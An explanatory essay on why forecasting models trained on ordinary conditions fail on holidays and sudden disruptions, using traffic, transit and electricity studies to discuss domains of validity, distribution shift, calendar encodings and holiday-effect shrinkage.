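# Why models fail in rare conditions, and how to record where they hold

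## Regimes, ordinary conditions and domains of validity

Road authorities forecast hourly traffic at a given point for a coming day. On most Wednesdays, traffic on a city road climbs to a morning peak, eases, rises again in the late afternoon and falls at night. A forecast based on this pattern will be about right on nearly every Wednesday. But Christmas Day 2019 was also a Wednesday, and the same forecast would have predicted rush-hour traffic when few people were commuting.

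Such a forecast comes from a predictive model, a rule that takes known quantities (the inputs, such as recent vehicle counts, the hour and the day of the week) and estimates one not yet known (the outcome). Developers choose a general form with many adjustable numbers, and a program trains the model by adjusting those numbers until the estimates come close to what happened in past records. A flexible rule can reproduce its training records and still do badly on new ones, so developers hold some records back and score the model on those. Zheng, Bagloee and Sarvi (2025), in *A comparative study of deep learning and ensemble learning*, did this with three years of hourly counts from six sites, three on Melbourne streets with traffic signals and three on Californian freeways. They trained on January 2017 to August 2018, used the last four months of 2018 to make choices such as when to stop training,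 and tested on all of 2019.

Those twenty months of training data contain 87 Wednesdays. They contain one Christmas Day, and it fell on a Monday.

### Regimes and overall error

A regime is a set of conditions under which the quantity being predicted behaves in one consistent way. For a commuter road, working days are one regime and public holidays another. Ordinary conditions are the regime or regimes that make up nearly all of the training data, and a rare regime has few or no examples there. Sometimes developers remove all the examples of a rare regime. *Representation learning of rare temporal conditions for travel time prediction* (2022) cites travel-time studies that removed holidays while preparing their data, and *Deep Learning for Short-Term Traffic Flow Prediction* (2016) left out public holidays and weekends.

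Economists use the word in much the same sense. Hamilton (2005), in *Regime-Switching Models*, begins with a series in which each value depends on the one before it:

yₜ = c + φyₜ₋₁ + εₜ

Here φ is how strongly the last value carries over, ε is random noise, and the constant c helps to set the average level of the series. A financial crisis or a new government policy may move c from c₁ to c₂ without changing anything else. That is enough for a change of regime, and a model that still uses c₁ will keep forecasting a return to the old level.

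The encyclopedia entry *Econometrics* notes that researchers can observe the current regime directly only in special situations, and more often have to infer it from the data. Anyone can read public holidays off a calendar, but the calendar is a good but imperfect guide to the regime, because behaviour defines the regime. At one of the Melbourne sites, Zheng and colleagues found that traffic on 27, 30 and 31 December 2019 also departed from the usual weekly pattern, though none of those days was a public holiday. They suspect that many people had taken leave.

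How finely to divide conditions into regimes is a matter of judgement. *Deep Learning for Short-Term Traffic Flow Prediction* applies the term to changes in traffic flow itself, and its models made their largest errors when traffic moved from one regime to another. Finer divisions describe behaviour better but leave fewer cases in each regime for training or testing.

Once someone has settled on a division, a model's overall error breaks up exactly. Let wₖ be the share of cases that fall in regime k, and let eₖ be the regime error, the model's average error within that regime. Then

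E = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … = Σ wₖeₖ

with the shares adding up to one. This holds for any error that is a plain average over cases, such as the mean absolute error. (For the root mean squared error it holds for the square.) Take some invented figures: a model is off by 40 vehicles an hour on ordinary days and by 400 on holidays, and holidays make up 3% of days. The overall error is 0.97 × 40 + 0.03 × 400, or about 51. Nobody who uses the forecast on a holiday gets an error of 51.

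Each regime's share of the data depends on the period and can change while the model stays the same. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) treats this as a separate type of shift, in which the data are a weighted sum of sub-populations and only the weights change. In Melbourne, two of the seven days from 25 to 31 December are public holidays. With the same invented errors of 40 for ordinary days and 400 for public holidays, the overall error for that week is 5/7 × 40 + 2/7 × 400, or about 143, although the model is no worse on either kind of day than it was in August.

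### Domain of validity

A model's domain of validity is the set of conditions under which someone has shown that its error stays within a stated bound. If the bound in the example is 60 vehicles an hour, the domain includes working days but not holidays, even though the overall error of 51 is within the bound.

The definition follows a finding in the National Research Council's *Model Validation and Prediction* (2012), a chapter from a US scientific advisory body on the reliability of complex computer models. The council found that nobody can justify simply declaring a model "validated". A proper statement has to name the quantity the model predicts, the accuracy, and the domain in which the model achieves it. (The council's term is "domain of applicability". Chemists write of an applicability domain and makers of automated vehicles of an operational design domain, with differences that matter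 later.)

Traffic engineers have a conventional bound to hand. The GEH statistic compares a modelled hourly volume M with the actual count C:

GEH = √(2(M − C)² / (M + C))

Zheng and colleagues give the usual reading, in which a score of 5 or less is acceptable and anything above 10 is unacceptable. A forecast of 1,000 vehicles scores 4.9 against a count of 850 and about 27 against a holiday count of 300.

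Under the definition, a model must be shown to work in a regime, so an untested regime lies outside the domain of validity even if the model would do well there. Showing that a model works is easy where conditions repeat often. The National Research Council compares two forecasts of the next day's maximum temperature in Norman, Oklahoma. Over many days, 90% of actual temperatures fell within 6°F of the National Weather Service's forecast, and within 14°F of a forecast that repeated today's maximum. Nobody needs to understand the physics in either method to get those figures. Christmas comes only once a year, so direct evidence about it builds up very slowly.

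Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) raised an older and more radical objection in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*. They argued that validating a model of a natural system is impossible because natural systems are never closed, more than one model can produce the same results, and agreement between prediction and observation only partly confirms a model. This seems right as an argument against calling a model valid without qualification, and the council too holds that there is at most a body of evidence for a model. The objection has less force against a bounded claim such as "within 60 vehicles an hour on working days in 2019". It still applies to extending such a claim from last year's working days to next year's, which assumes that the regime has stayed the same.

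### Input shift and relation shift

New conditions can differ from the training data in the inputs that turn up or in what follows from them. Write X for the inputs and Y for the outcome. The probability of seeing a given pair is

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X)

where P(X) describes how often each input occurs and P(Y | X) describes which outcomes follow from it. An input shift changes P(X) and leaves P(Y | X) alone. A relation shift changes P(Y | X), so that the same inputs now lead to different outcomes. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a work on models of student learning, defines both under their common names, covariate shift and concept drift. It rates concept drift as perhaps the harder to adapt to, since P(Y | X) is the very thing that a model of this sort estimates.

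Suppose a model uses each hour's traffic count to forecast the next hour's. A nearby bridge closes, and the detour sends 2,400 vehicles an hour past a counter that had never recorded more than 1,800. This is an input shift if only the input is new and the relationship between one hour's count and the next has not changed.

The training data cannot show whether that "if" holds, because they contain no hour with 2,400 vehicles and so give no value of P(Y | X) at that point to compare with the new one. A road near its capacity may jam, and then the relation has changed as well. To address this gap in the usual definition, *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) proposes matching new inputs with old ones by optimal transport, a method for pairing two sets of points so that the total distance between them is as small as possible, and then comparing the outcomes that follow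 from the matched inputs. The result is well defined even where the two sets of inputs do not overlap, but it depends on what counts as a close match.

*TimeOmni-o1* (2026), which describes a forecasting system that joins a time-series model to a language model, contains an example of a relation shift. The task is to forecast hourly traffic on a Californian freeway from midnight at the start of Thanksgiving Day, 24 November 2016. The input is the previous 120 hours, Saturday to Wednesday, which show the usual commuter cycle. In most weeks, a morning rush follows an evening like that Wednesday's. On Thanksgiving, the right forecast looks more like a weekend, with traffic building slowly through the morning to a broad high around midday, far below the usual weekday peaks.

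The traffic counts up to midnight show no sign of this. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) notes that relation shift is especially hard to notice because detecting it requires observed outcomes. On the freeway, those outcomes can't be observed until the morning's traffic.

The counts do not record whether people were going to work, which is what changed on Thanksgiving. *When Shift Happens* (2025) analyses hidden causes of this sort. When an unobserved variable shifts, the inputs, the outcomes and the relation between them can all shift at once, and adding an input that carries information about the hidden variable helps the model in new conditions. A holiday flag, set to 1 on public holidays and 0 on other days, is one such input. With the flag, holiday inputs lead to a quiet morning this year as they did last year, so what was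 a relation shift becomes a rare input value. Whether a change is an input shift or a relation shift therefore depends partly on which inputs the developer chose. However, the flag does not give the model more holidays to learn from, and Zheng and colleagues found that long-range forecasts with a flag were still less accurate in holiday weeks than in an ordinary week.

### Three kinds of rare regime

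Some rare regimes recur on dates known in advance, mainly public holidays, but also planned roadworks and football fixtures. A developer can add these dates to the model as a calendar feature and collect records of earlier occasions, so most of the work happens before the day arrives. The number of earlier occasions limits how well this approach works.

Crashes and sudden storms also recur, but without notice, so calendar features do not help a model predict their effects, though fresh observations can. Zheng and colleagues found that their neural networks forecast holiday traffic much better one hour ahead than thirty days ahead, because the latest counts already reflected the change. They did not run the same comparison for crashes, but the same reasoning applies as long as the disruption lasts longer than the delay in the data. Such counts are not available for a forecast made weeks ahead,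 so the best a planner can do is assume an event and see what the model predicts, which Zheng and colleagues call what-if analysis.

A pandemic may be a lasting break, after which the old ordinary conditions do not return, or not for years. Hamilton's framework shows how this differs from a storm. Let p₁₁ be the probability that the ordinary regime continues from one day to the next, and p₂₂ the probability that the unusual one does. In the long run the ordinary regime's share of days is

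(1 − p₂₂) / (2 − p₁₁ − p₂₂)

If p₁₁ is 0.99 and p₂₂ is 0.5, which might suit storms that tend to last a day or two, 98% of days are ordinary. If the change is permanent, p₂₂ is 1 and the share of ordinary days falls to zero. All the weight in the formula for overall error then moves to the new regime, and a test score from before the break no longer applies to the conditions in which people will use the model.

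The remedy for a lasting break is to estimate the model again on data from after it, which in Hamilton's equation means replacing c₁ with c₂. Doing the same after a three-day storm would make the model less accurate on the ordinary days that follow. A flag for pandemics could not help predict the first one in the records, because there would be no earlier one to learn from. It is often unclear at the time which of these situations applies. Hamilton thinks it prudent to allow for a return to the earlier regime (p₂₂ below 1) even after a fundamental change of government policy. He also warns that data usually contain few switches between regimes, which makes it hard to estimate accurately what drives them.

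### Inside the data and inside the domain

People often describe a model's limits in terms of interpolation and extrapolation. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) and *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) both define a model as interpolating when a new case lies within the convex hull of the training cases and extrapolating when it lies outside. The convex hull is the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains all the points. With one input, it is the range from the lowest value to the highest, and with two, it is the area enclosed by a rubber band stretched around the points on a graph.

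It is tempting to conclude that a model is safe inside the hull and unsafe outside. Neither half holds up.

When a model has many inputs, almost every new case lies outside the hull of the training data. Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem about points drawn evenly from a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the chance that a new point lands in the hull goes to zero unless the number of training points exceeds roughly 2^(d/2) ÷ d. The neural networks in the Melbourne and California study took 720 hourly counts as input. For d = 720 the threshold is a number with 106 digits, and the training period had 14,592 hours. Traffic counts are not spread evenly through a ball, so the threshold is only indicative, but Balestriero and colleagues found the same pattern in real images. They took a trained network's internal representation of pictures from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and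 measured how many test images fell inside the hull of the training images. The share was 90% in 10 of the representation's dimensions, 26% in 20 and 1% in 30. Networks of this general kind still classify new photographs well, so being outside the hull is weak evidence that a model will fail.

A model can also fail inside the range of conditions covered by its tests. The National Research Council illustrates this with a model of how long a ball takes to fall, tested on a basketball, a baseball and a bowling ball dropped from up to 60 metres. Its inputs include the ball's radius and density, and on a graph of those two quantities a softball lies within the triangle formed by the three tested balls. This does not guarantee an accurate prediction for a softball dropped from 40 metres, because nobody had dropped one and a softball also differs from the tested balls in ways the model leaves out,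 such as the smoothness of its surface. On a cautious reading, the domain of validity contains only the three tested balls.

The holiday Wednesday is the same sort of case. The training data contain many examples of 8 a.m., of Wednesdays and of counts like the previous evening's. They also include one 25 December, though it did not fall on a Wednesday. Checking each input separately against its range would find nothing wrong.

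Anyone who has the training data can check whether a model's inputs fall inside its range before the outcome arrives. Supporting the claim that they also fall inside the model's domain of validity takes outcomes from the regime in question, because that claim is about the model's errors. The council suggests mapping a model's domain partly by the phenomena that govern the result, such as whether a material melts or a flow turns turbulent, as well as by input values. For a road, one such phenomenon is whether people are travelling to work.

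## Holidays and disruptions in traffic and demand forecasts

### A forecast issued at midnight

Public holidays are the easiest rare condition to study because their dates are known in advance. In *On the Encoding of Calendar Features in Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models*, Kreusel, Beichter and colleagues (2026) tested 24-hour forecasts, each starting at midnight, on nine sets of hourly records, including traffic at 30 sensors in Madrid. The Madrid test ran through 2019, so one forecast covered Wednesday 1 May, Labour Day in Spain.

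As was the case before Thanksgiving in California, the latest counts and the weekday both suggest a morning rush, and only the date suggests a quiet day. The table shows invented counts for one road during such a holiday. The forecast is the usual Wednesday pattern. The last column gives the GEH score, for which 5 or less is acceptable and anything above 10 is unacceptable.

| Hour beginning | Forecast (vehicles) | Count (vehicles) | GEH |
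|---|---|---|---|
| 3 a.m. | 200 | 250 | 3.3 |
| 6 a.m. | 700 | 250 | 20.6 |
| 8 a.m. | 1,900 | 400 | 44.2 |
| Noon | 1,300 | 900 | 12.1 |
| 6 p.m. | 1,800 | 1,000 | 21.4 |
| 11 p.m. | 500 | 450 | 2.3 |

The forecast is accurate in the hours after midnight, because few people drive then on any day. It is first too high at 6 a.m., when early commuters would normally set out, and by 8 a.m. it exceeds the actual count by 1,500 vehicles. The gap narrows around midday as people drive to lunch or out of town, widens again during the usual evening rush, and has almost closed by 11 p.m. A planner who issued the forecast at midnight could not use any of these counts, but one who issues a new forecast every hour has the low 6 a.m. count by 7 a.m. and can lower the forecast for 8 a.m.

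To compare errors across traffic, electricity and water, Kreusel and colleagues used the mean absolute scaled error, or MASE. They divided each forecast's mean absolute error by the error that simple copying from a week earlier (168 hours) had made over the preceding months:

MASE = mean |Yₜ − Ŷₜ| ÷ mean |Yₛ − Yₛ₋₁₆₈|

Here Y is an actual value and Ŷ is a forecast. The first average covers the 24 forecast hours, and the second covers the model's input record. A MASE of 1 means that the forecast's average error is as large as the usual error from copying the previous week's values, and lower is better.

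They ran four time-series foundation models, Chronos-2, TabPFN-TS-3, TiRex-2 and TimesFM-3. These forecasting models are pretrained on many series and then applied to a new one without further training. Besides the Madrid traffic, the data covered subway and bus passengers in New York, bicycle hire in Washington, electricity load in Germany (four series) and household water use in Alicante. Without calendar features, the models' average MASE ranged from 0.60 to 0.77 on ordinary days and from 2.12 to 2.82 on holidays.

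Copying the previous week's values had an error of 0.97 on ordinary days and 2.94 on holidays. The pretrained models were 20% to 38% more accurate than copying on ordinary days, but only 4% to 28% more accurate on holidays. On Madrid's holidays, TabPFN-TS-3 was barely better than copying, with an error of 3.87 compared with 3.88.

### What a holiday flag repairs

Zheng and colleagues supplied the missing information as seven calendar features: the hour, day of the week, day of the month, day of the year, month, quarter and a public-holiday flag. They tried these with four models: a plain RNN, an LSTM, Informer and XGBoost. The first two are recurrent neural networks, which read the counts one hour at a time, and the LSTM has extra memory cells for long sequences. Informer is a network that can draw directly on any part of its input. XGBoost adds up the results of many decision trees, and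 it received only the calendar features, without recent traffic counts.

The features greatly improved some of the thirty-day forecasts. At the first Melbourne site, the LSTM's average GEH over 2019 fell from 11.19 to 1.85, while Informer's fell only from 3.63 to 3.56. Most of the LSTM's gain probably came from the hour and weekday features, since without them its forecasts stayed close to average traffic after the first day.

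Zheng and colleagues compared a holiday week with an ordinary week at two of their six sites. The Melbourne holiday week ran from 25 to 31 December 2019, with public holidays on the first two days. The Californian one ran from 4 to 10 July and had one public holiday. The ordinary week began on 1 August. Averaged over four models, GEH was 173.51% higher in the Melbourne holiday week than in the ordinary week, and 61.24% higher in the Californian one.

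The four appear to be the LSTM with calendar features, XGBoost, and Informer with and without the features. If so, three of the four already had a holiday flag, and much of the rise is error that remained despite it. Over all of 2019, these models averaged a GEH of about 2.7 at the Melbourne site and 3.5 at the Californian one. If the August week was typical of the year, GEH in the holiday weeks was around 7 in Melbourne and 6 in California, which is outside the acceptable range but below 10. Only one day of the Californian week, 4 July, was a public holiday, so the rise on that day was probably well above 61%.

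These results come from only one holiday week per site. In the Melbourne comparison, the last week of December also fell at the end of a thirty-day forecast and the August week at the start of one, so part of the 173.51% may come from forecasting further ahead. That part is probably small for most of the models with calendar features. The LSTM with these features was about as accurate thirty days ahead as six hours ahead, and XGBoost doesn't use recent counts, which could go out of date. Informer, however, became less accurate as the horizon grew.

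On 25 and 26 December, forecasts from the models with calendar features followed the change in traffic, while those from Informer without these features barely changed. Zheng and colleagues examined XGBoost's forecasts with SHAP, which divides each prediction into contributions from its inputs. At 8 a.m. on 26 December, the holiday flag greatly lowered the forecast, as a developer would hope.

A holiday flag cannot help on 27, 30 and 31 December, the days with unusual traffic that were not public holidays. Some models made considerable errors on these days, but XGBoost's forecasts reflected the change on all three. SHAP showed that a high value of the day-of-year feature had greatly reduced its forecast for 8 a.m. on 27 December. The training period contains only one late December, in 2017, so XGBoost was in effect repeating that year's pattern. This should work as long as people take leave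 on much the same dates each year, but it would be of little use around Easter, which moves by up to five weeks.

In holiday weeks, Informer improved more than the other neural networks when it forecast only one hour ahead using the day's latest counts. XGBoost does not take counts as inputs, so it cannot adjust its forecasts in this way. A model built only on the calendar is therefore well suited to planning a month ahead, but it handles days poorly when they do not follow the pattern expected from the calendar.

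### More flags

A developer can give days such as 27 December their own flag. In *Forecasting of the Montreal Subway Smart Card Entry Logs with Event Data*, Toqué, Côme and colleagues (2020) forecast how many passengers would enter each of Montréal's 68 metro stations in each 15-minute period, up to a year ahead. Besides public holidays, they flagged 24 December, 31 December, the Christmas school holiday and two parts of the university summer. They also used the transit operator's calendar of concerts, matches and other events.

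Their records from Lucien-L'Allier station show why the extra detail is needed. On Monday 3 April 2017, entries had the usual morning and evening peaks. The following Monday, a rock concert near the station ended at eleven at night and sent a sharp burst of passengers into the metro. Monday 17 April was Easter Monday, and entries were lower throughout the day. All three days share the same weekday and month, so a model with only those features would give them the same forecast. But Toqué and colleagues point out that a model cannot use event information at a station that hosted no events in the training data.

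A written description can carry more detail than a flag. In *TimeOmni-o1*, a language model turns a text about an event, such as a holiday, into an instruction for the forecasting model. The instruction gives the hours the event should affect and the direction, shape and relative size of the effect. The example instructions used in training came from another language model that had access to the actual outcomes, so they were probably better informed than anything a planner could write the day before.

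How finely to divide holidays into groups is less clear. A study by Ziel (2018), which Kreusel and colleagues summarise, compared 31 ways of representing holidays in forecasts of German electricity load. Modelling holidays cut the error by more than 80% on holidays and by about 10% on ordinary days. Finer groupings did not consistently improve on coarser ones, perhaps because each finer group has fewer past examples.

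The 10% gain on ordinary days probably arises because holidays also distort later forecasts. A model that relies on last week's values will forecast a quiet Wednesday for 8 May, unless one of its inputs marks 1 May as a holiday.

### Seven encodings for a pretrained model

Training an ordinary model determines how much a holiday flag lowers its forecast. Users of a time-series foundation model usually don't train it further, so one of the few things they can choose is the encoding, the form in which the calendar enters the model. Kreusel and colleagues compared seven encodings of the same facts: the hour, the weekday and whether the day is a public holiday.

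Three of the encodings are conventional and include a holiday flag. The ordinal encoding numbers the hours from 0 to 23 and the days of the week from 0 to 6. The one-hot encoding uses a separate 0-or-1 input for each hour and each day of the week, for a total of 32 inputs including the flag. The cyclic encoding turns hours and days of the week into sines and cosines, so that 11 p.m. is close to midnight.

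The other four are target encodings, which replace a calendar label with the average of past values under that label. For a label x, such as "8 a.m. on a Wednesday",

T(x) = (1 / n) Σ Yₜ

where the sum runs over the n past hours with that label. The input for 8 a.m. on a working Wednesday is then the average 8 a.m. count on earlier Wednesdays, in vehicles per hour.

The target encodings treat holidays differently. One counts a holiday as a Sunday, so the input for 8 a.m. on 1 May is the average 8 a.m. count over past Sundays and holidays. Another treats holidays as an eighth day of the week with its own average. A third has a separate holiday average for each day of the week, so it averages Wednesday holidays only with other Wednesday holidays. The last supplies two averages, one for the day of the week and one for holidays or non-holidays, whichever applies.

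The table gives the MASE on holidays, averaged over the nine datasets.

| Encoding | Chronos-2 | TabPFN-TS-3 | TiRex-2 | TimesFM-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No calendar features | 2.23 | 2.82 | 2.16 | 2.12 |
| Ordinal, with flag | 1.56 | 1.30 | 2.08 | 1.38 |
| One-hot, with flag | 2.02 | 1.37 | 2.26 | 1.55 |
| Cyclic, with flag | 1.63 | 1.23 | 2.22 | 1.31 |
| Holiday as Sunday | 1.25 | 1.16 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
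| Holiday as eighth weekday | 1.24 | 1.22 | 1.26 | 1.06 |
| Weekday-specific holidays | 1.42 | 1.67 | 1.54 | 1.25 |
| Two separate averages | 1.23 | 1.36 | 2.10 | 1.03 |

Counting a holiday as a Sunday cut the holiday error by between 43% and 59%, and for three of the four models no other encoding did better. The three flags were less dependable. They more than halved TabPFN-TS-3's error but barely changed TiRex-2's, which two of them slightly increased. This is plausible because a flag only labels the day, so the model has to infer the holiday's effect from past holidays, whereas a target encoding supplies a typical level in the units of the forecast.

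The models in these tests had few past holidays to learn from. Each received the previous 8,192 hours, or about 49 weeks, which is slightly too short to include the same date a year earlier. For 1 May 2019, the record begins in late May 2018, so the model has to estimate any holiday effect from other holidays. Madrid's published scores imply only 12 holidays in the test year. The weekday-specific encoding splits these few holidays by weekday and may have no example for a particular weekday, which probably explains why it was the weakest target encoding for three of the four models.

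Counting holidays as Sundays gets around the shortage by adding about 49 Sundays to the average, but it assumes that holidays resemble Sundays, which fits some cities better than others. Kreusel and colleagues also used the Sunday encoding as a forecast without a model. It scored 1.41 on holidays in Madrid and 2.82 on holidays on the New York subway, though its scores on ordinary days were similar (0.92 and 0.99), possibly because many New Yorkers work on some public holidays, such as Columbus Day. For TimesFM-3 on the subway data, the two separate averages gave a lower holiday error (1.47) than the Sunday encoding (1.60). No encoding improved TiRex-2 much on the subway's holidays.

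Over all nine datasets, this table of averages had a MASE of 1.54 on holidays and 1.09 on other days. Without calendar features, all four foundation models did worse than the table on holidays but much better on other days. A foundation model with a good holiday encoding did better on holidays than the table or any model without calendar features. The best combination, TimesFM-3 with holidays encoded as Sundays, still had a MASE of 1.00 on holidays, compared with 0.61 on other days.

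### The effect on ordinary days

Adding calendar features can make forecasts for non-holidays less accurate. With holidays encoded as Sundays, TimesFM-3's MASE on non-holidays rose from 0.602 to 0.613. Chronos-2's rose from 0.635 to 0.663 with the one-hot encoding but fell a little with target encodings. TabPFN-TS-3 improved on non-holidays with every encoding, by up to 12%. Kreusel and colleagues suggest that a model that already extracts daily and weekly patterns from past values gains nothing from features that repeat them, and that the extra inputs dilute the signal.

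*Machine Learning and Time-Series Foundation Models for Day-Ahead Electricity Forecasting* (Vasulkar, Kernan Freire and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar trade-off for a single building of The Hague University of Applied Sciences, in Delft. The researchers forecast its hourly electricity use for 57 days in February and March 2024, 11 of them holidays. They ran TimesFM 3.0 once on past consumption alone and once with 30 additional inputs. The extra inputs reduced the mean absolute error on holidays from 34.40 to 24.76 kWh, but raised it on working days from 16.65 to 18.85 kWh and slightly on weekends. Over all 57 days, the error barely changed, from 20.01 to 19.97 kWh.

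The improvement on holidays cannot be attributed to the calendar alone, because only 21 of the 30 inputs describe the calendar and the university's schedule. Seven others describe the weather, and two give the consumption 24 hours and one week earlier. The weather inputs were measured on the day itself, so they would not have been available the night before. This probably matters little, because replacing them with archived weather forecasts raised the overall error by only 0.17 kWh.

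The university's holidays, which are its own closure days, are also more frequent than public holidays. They make up 115 of the 573 days in the full record, or about one in five.

A longer run of the version with extra inputs covered 566 days and all 115 holidays. The mean absolute error was 17.89 kWh on holidays and 16.86 kWh on working days. Because the building uses about half as much electricity on holidays, the holiday error was about twice as large relative to consumption. The root mean squared error, which gives more weight to large misses, was 34.97 kWh on holidays and 23.81 kWh on working days. In absolute terms, most holiday forecasts were therefore about as good as any others, but a few were badly wrong.

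### Disruptions without a date

Bogotá's bus operator could not have used a calendar to predict the national protest that forced stations to close without warning in November 2019, or the pandemic four months later. *Share, Collaborate, Benchmark* (Caicedo, González and colleagues, 2023) tested forecasting models on both disruptions, using daily passenger counts from 147 stations of the city's bus rapid transit system between August 2015 and May 2021. The models were trained on the first three years of data and used three weeks of counts to forecast the next week.

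They tested 14 combinations of model and method. Two used ARIMA and SARIMA, traditional statistical models that estimate each value from earlier values and errors. The others used three kinds of neural network, including an LSTM. Some networks forecast a single station and others the whole system at once. Some kept the parameters they had learned before the test, while others retrained as each new day's data arrived.

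A closed station has no passengers, and dividing by zero would make the usual percentage error infinite. Caicedo and colleagues therefore took the arctangent of the percentage error, which cannot exceed about 1.57. For small errors the two nearly agree, so a score of 0.09 means that a forecast was off by roughly 9%. A forecast of twice the actual number scores 0.79. To separate the effects of different conditions, they fitted a regression to each model's daily error:

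errorₜ = α + β₁ × pandemicₜ + β₂ × protestₜ + β₃ × calendarₜ + noise

The pandemic and protest terms are 1 on days in those periods and 0 otherwise, and the calendar term stands for similar indicators of Saturdays and holidays. The constant α is the error on a normal weekday, and each β is the error that a condition adds to it. For the best models, the error is 0.09 in stable conditions and the pandemic adds 0.12, so the total error in the pandemic is about 0.21. The paper's summary table lists 0.09 for stable conditions, 0.12 for the pandemic and 0.20 for the protest as if all three were totals.

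Holidays raised the error of every model, even though Caicedo and colleagues had included a holiday variable. The increase ranged from 0.12 to 0.78, and was 0.27 for the LSTM that forecast all stations and was retrained daily. The holiday variable also covers Sundays, and three years of training data contain more than 150 of them, so rarity cannot fully explain the increase. Some of it may come from the error measure, because missing by 500 passengers is a larger percentage error on a quiet day. Public holidays themselves still seem to have been hard to forecast, since errors in the stable period peaked around Christmas, Easter and long weekends.

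The protest added between 0.15 and 0.25 to the forecast error, and daily retraining hardly helped. For the LSTM that forecast all stations, the added error was 0.247 without retraining and 0.244 with it. Caicedo and colleagues rank another network slightly ahead of the rest, but the ranking deserves little weight because they give that network's added error as 0.175 in the text, 0.20 in the summary table and 0.146 in the appendix.

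Retraining made a very large difference during the pandemic. Single-station networks that were not retrained had an added error of 0.70 to 0.82, and their forecasts were still poor a year later. The retrained LSTM for all stations did best, with an added error of 0.12 averaged over the whole pandemic period, including the bad first weeks. Its error took about a month and a half to settle, compared with an average of three months for retrained single-station models.

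The time a model needs to settle probably also explains the result for the protest, which lasted about a month and ended before the models had enough new data to adjust.

Both events closed stations unexpectedly, and the models kept forecasting passengers at those stations because their inputs didn't include the closures. The operator knew which stations it had closed, so this source of error could be fixed without retraining the models.

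## Why training on ordinary conditions produces these errors

The simplest reason a model fails in rare conditions is that it lacks an input, such as the station closures in Bogotá. A few lines of arithmetic are enough to calculate how large the failure will be.

### A missing variable

Suppose a road carries 1,000 vehicles an hour at 8 a.m. on ordinary days and 600 on holidays, and holidays make up 4% of days. If the model has no input that separates the two, it has to give a single forecast, f, for both. Training picks the f with the lowest average error. For squared error, that average is

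0.96 × (1,000 − f)² + 0.04 × (600 − f)²

which is lowest at the mean, 0.96 × 1,000 + 0.04 × 600 = 984. For absolute error, the best f is the median, 1,000. Lowering it by one vehicle would add one vehicle of error on 96% of days and remove one on only 4%.

On a holiday, the two forecasts are too high by 384 and 400 vehicles. Their GEH scores are 13.6 and 14.1, both in the unacceptable range. The training worked correctly, since each forecast is the single number that minimizes its measure of error. Another century of records would not change the forecast of 984. Under absolute error, holidays have no influence on the forecast until they make up half of all days.

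Other inputs can partly stand in for the missing one. With squared error, the best forecast for inputs X is

1,000 × P(ordinary | X) + 600 × P(holiday | X)

If the model has the weekday as an input and 10% of Mondays are holidays, it will forecast 960 for every Monday. That cuts the holiday error from 384 to 360, but raises the error on ordinary Mondays from 16 to 40. A very low count at 6 a.m. is much stronger evidence of a holiday than the weekday is.

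A stand-in is useful only while it remains a reliable sign of the thing it replaces. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe a neural network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. Using the marks made the network more accurate on its training data, because they reflected the doctors' judgment, which may have drawn on information missing from the photographs. In a clinic that used the network to make the diagnosis, doctors would not yet have drawn any marks, so the network could not rely on them.

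A missing holiday variable can also spoil the forecasts for the days that follow. *Forecasting at Scale* (Taylor and Letham, 2017) tested four automatic forecasting methods on the number of events people created each day on Facebook, which drops sharply around Christmas and New Year. All four overreacted to the drop because none of them adequately modelled the yearly cycle.

### Too few examples

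Taylor and Letham's own model, Prophet, includes the missing variable. It adds up a trend g, repeating weekly and yearly patterns s, holiday effects h and random noise ε:

y(t) = g(t) + s(t) + h(t) + ε

An analyst lists the holidays by name, and each gets its own effect, κ, which is added to the forecast on that holiday's dates. The prior for κ, meaning the distribution assumed before the model is fitted to data, is normal with mean zero and variance ν². It pulls the estimated effect towards zero, most strongly for holidays with few past examples.

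To see how strong it is, treat the trend and the repeating patterns as known and subtract them from the data. What is left on the holiday's n past dates is r₁, …, rₙ, and each of these is κ plus noise with variance σ². Prophet looks for the most probable κ given both the data and the prior, which means minimising

Σ (rᵢ − κ)² / 2σ² + κ² / 2ν²

Setting the derivative with respect to κ to zero gives

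κ̂ = n / (n + λ) × r̄, where λ = σ² / ν²

Here r̄ is the average of the n past effects. The estimate is r̄ multiplied by the shrinkage factor n/(n + λ), which approaches 1 as n grows.

On the example road, the true effect is −400 vehicles. The table shows what the model would forecast for a holiday if λ were 4 and past holidays had averaged exactly that effect.

| Past holidays | Share of the effect recovered | Forecast | Error |
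|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/5 | 920 | 320 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 867 | 267 |
| 20 | 5/6 | 667 | 67 |
| 76 | 19/20 | 620 | 20 |

A yearly holiday with its own effect takes 76 years to provide 76 examples. An analyst can speed this up by giving all public holidays one shared effect. With ten holidays a year, three years of data provide 30 examples and recover 88% of the average effect, but Christmas and a minor bank holiday then get the same correction.

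A λ of 4 is only an illustration, and it shrinks the estimated holiday effect heavily. If ordinary days vary by about 100 vehicles (σ = 100), it implies ν = 50, which amounts to assuming that a holiday rarely changes traffic by more than 100 vehicles. An analyst who expected changes of around 400 would set ν to 400, so λ would be 1/16 and two holidays would recover 97% of the effect. Prophet's default prior is similarly weak. Nextjournal's *Facebook Prophet*, a copy of the software's documentation, describes the prior's scale of 10 as providing "very little regularization", which means very little pull towards zero.

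The same document gives an example of tightening the prior. The data are the logarithm of daily views of the Wikipedia page on Peyton Manning, an American football player, and the "holidays" are 14 playoff games, 3 of which were also Super Bowls. Reducing the prior's scale from 10 to 0.05 lowered the estimated playoff effect by 2%, from 1.23 to 1.21, and the additional Super Bowl effect by 18%, from 1.18 to 0.96. The formula predicts the direction of these changes but not their exact sizes, because every Super Bowl also counts as a playoff game and the model estimates the two effects together.

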